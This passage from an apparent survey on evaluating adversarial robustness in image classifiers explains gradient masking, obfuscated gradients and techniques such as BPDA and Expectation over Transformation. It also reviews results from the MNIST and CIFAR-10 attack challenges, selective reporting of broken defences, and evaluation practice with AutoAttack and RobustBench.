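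The plots alone are an unreliable test of robustness. Another MNIST network was trained with logit pairing between clean and adversarial images, but with the ordinary loss computed only on clean images. Its plot showed a local maximum at the input, yet the network kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack.

On Tiny ImageNet, the weak attack also made the less robust of two models appear more robust. With ten PGD steps, a logit-pairing model that Kannan and colleagues had released had 31.8% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for a model that Mosbach and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples. With 400 larger steps, the accuracies fell to 10.0% and 19.5%, and with 100 starts they fell to 3.6% and 16.3%.

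Mosbach and colleagues found that adding adversarial logit pairing to training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images raised MNIST accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9%. They are unsure whether such gains are real robustness or another effect of the distorted loss surface. The 1.7-point gain could also be chance, since the comparison used 1,000 images and one trained network per method.

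### When the gradient is useless

Restarts and extra steps help little if the gradient has no connection to the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They use "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from how a defence is built. It takes three forms, each of which requires a different change to the attack:

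| Problem | Typical source | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: missing or incorrect | an operation such as rounding, or numerical instability | use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients: different each time | random changes to the input or the network | average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | a long loop of network evaluations | search over a new variable that avoids the loop |

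The first remedy is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real defence forwards to get the output, but when computing the gradient it replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth one that gives similar results. If the defence only cleans up an image slightly, the substitute can be the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well made the attack far less effective, or useless.

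Suppose a defence rounds the input of the one-dimensional model to the nearest 0.1. The output is then constant between jumps, so PGD never moves, and each restart tests only its starting point. With a budget of 0.3, a random start succeeds only if it is above 0.25, which happens with probability 1/12. If the attack ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, PGD can move again. Every start above 0.15 then succeeds, assuming steps of 0.1 and the left-hand slope at the kink, and the probability rises to 1/4. In the ten-coordinate model, ignoring the rounding raises the probability from about one in 62 billion to about one in a million, so the attacker still needs many restarts.

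Randomness in a defence can also send a search the wrong way. Suppose the defence instead shifts the input by +0.05 or −0.05 at random. At x = 0.12, one shift gives a slope of −12 and the other a slope of +2. An attack that uses one draw per step goes the wrong way half the time, and after one wrong step of 0.1 it ends at −0.3. Averaging the two slopes gives −5, which points towards the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this averaging Expectation over Transformation.

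With these changes, Athalye and colleagues reduced six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy, within the budgets that the defences' designers had chosen. Three of the six had been combined with adversarial training by their designers, and the figures for those three are for the defence without it. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Its principle offers no protection in theory, but the theoretically optimal attack failed because of imperfections in the actual system.

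A poor objective can make an attack fail, as it did with defensive distillation, an older defence. This defence trains the network with a softmax that divides the scores by a large constant. The deployed network omits the division, so its scores are very large and the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero. RobustML, a public list of defences and later analyses of them, lists the original claim as a 0.45% attack success rate on MNIST when the attacker may change 112 of the 784 pixels. Brendel and colleagues convert this to 99.06% accuracy and give 3.6% accuracy as the best later attack result, from Carlini and Wagner. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

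Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

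They warn that these signs may not cover every case. The ten-coordinate model, whose gradients are correct, would pass most of the checks. One step from the clean input does no better than many steps, random sampling finds no adversarial example, and above a budget of 1.06 even descent from the clean input succeeds. A black-box attack that tried both ends of each coordinate's range would reveal the problem, but the evaluator would have to think of running it.

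### Attacks that ignore part of the defence

An attack can have reliable gradients and many restarts but still optimise the wrong objective. Zimmermann and colleagues broke a detector-based defence that had originally been tested with an attack that ignored the detector. More restarts of that original attack would only have produced more images for the detector to reject.

A more recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence that combines predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. It had withstood several standard attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Adapting the attack to both reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1%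 on CIFAR-100, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The defence's gradients had been a poor guide for the search, although they had seemed meaningful because perturbations computed against it looked like the target class to a human eye.

The second and third causes overlap in this case, as in most of the cases Athalye and colleagues examined, because the attacker had to study the defence to repair the gradient. The same problem arises in evaluating language-model defences, where the attacker searches over discrete text instead of pixel values.

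### Two claims that held up

The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues have lost little accuracy under later attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, invited anyone to attack one of these networks with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and they published the results. These are some of the entries from attackers who had the weights:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
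| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Score difference with a chosen target class | 88.85% |
| February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| February 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 88.13% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The last entry was still the best when the challenge closed to submissions in May 2022. Going from one run to 50 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and nearly four years of further attacks lowered it by another 1.62 points.

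The companion list for CIFAR-10, *CIFAR10 challenge*, started in December 2017 with an accuracy of 47.04% under a single 20-step PGD run with a budget of 8/255. By August 2018, ten restarts of the same attack had lowered this to 45.21%, and a different attack had lowered it to 44.71%, which Brendel and colleagues still gave as the best outside result in 2019. Most of the drop came from the restarts, so the original figure was too high mainly because the search was too short.

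These later attacks are better evidence than 100,000 runs of one attack because they differ in objectives, starting points and use of gradients. However, the challenge ranks each submission separately, so taking the worst result for each image across all submissions could give a lower accuracy than any single submission.

On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy 1.37 points further than PGD with 50 restarts. This suggests some gradient masking, which would fit PGD's much larger failures on one of their MNIST networks under L2 budgets. The reported robustness also depends closely on the budget. At 0.33, a tenth above the training budget, Brendel and colleagues reduced accuracy to 49.1% with their boundary-following attack, while PGD reduced it only to 60.1%.

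### Selective reporting

Case reports don't show how often defences fail, because an attack that breaks a well-known defence is publishable but a month of failed attempts usually isn't. Many defences never face an independent attack. Nearly every case report would therefore describe a failure, even if most defences worked.

Two of the studies have better samples. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence accepted at one conference that claimed robustness against attackers with full access, except those with proofs, so their figure of seven out of nine does not come from selecting defences that attacks had broken. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and the accuracy of 13 fell more than 10 points below the reported figure. Both rates apply only to published defences of that period. Reviewers may favour papers with striking results, which are more likely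 to come from a weak evaluation.

If the new attack changes the objective, the steps and the number of starts together, a case report may also leave it unclear which change made the defence fail. Mosbach and colleagues' separate columns are more informative for this reason.

### Evaluation practice since then

Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching thoroughly over PGD's step size and number of steps, and using many restarts. If accuracy under attack is still falling when the compute budget runs out, the search was too short.

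An evaluator can check for a poor objective or masked gradients by trying several loss functions, adding an attack that uses no gradients, and raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The planted-example test of Zimmermann and colleagues can also reveal hidden layers that obstruct the attack. Detecting the third cause requires an adaptive attack, designed after studying the defence, with an objective that includes every component of the defence.

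Croce and Hein observe that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, which they attribute to the need to tune attacks for each defence. They therefore propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

RobustBench now lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and its organisers invite others to submit adaptive attacks. For *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 entry on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known attack, a difference of two images in 10,000.
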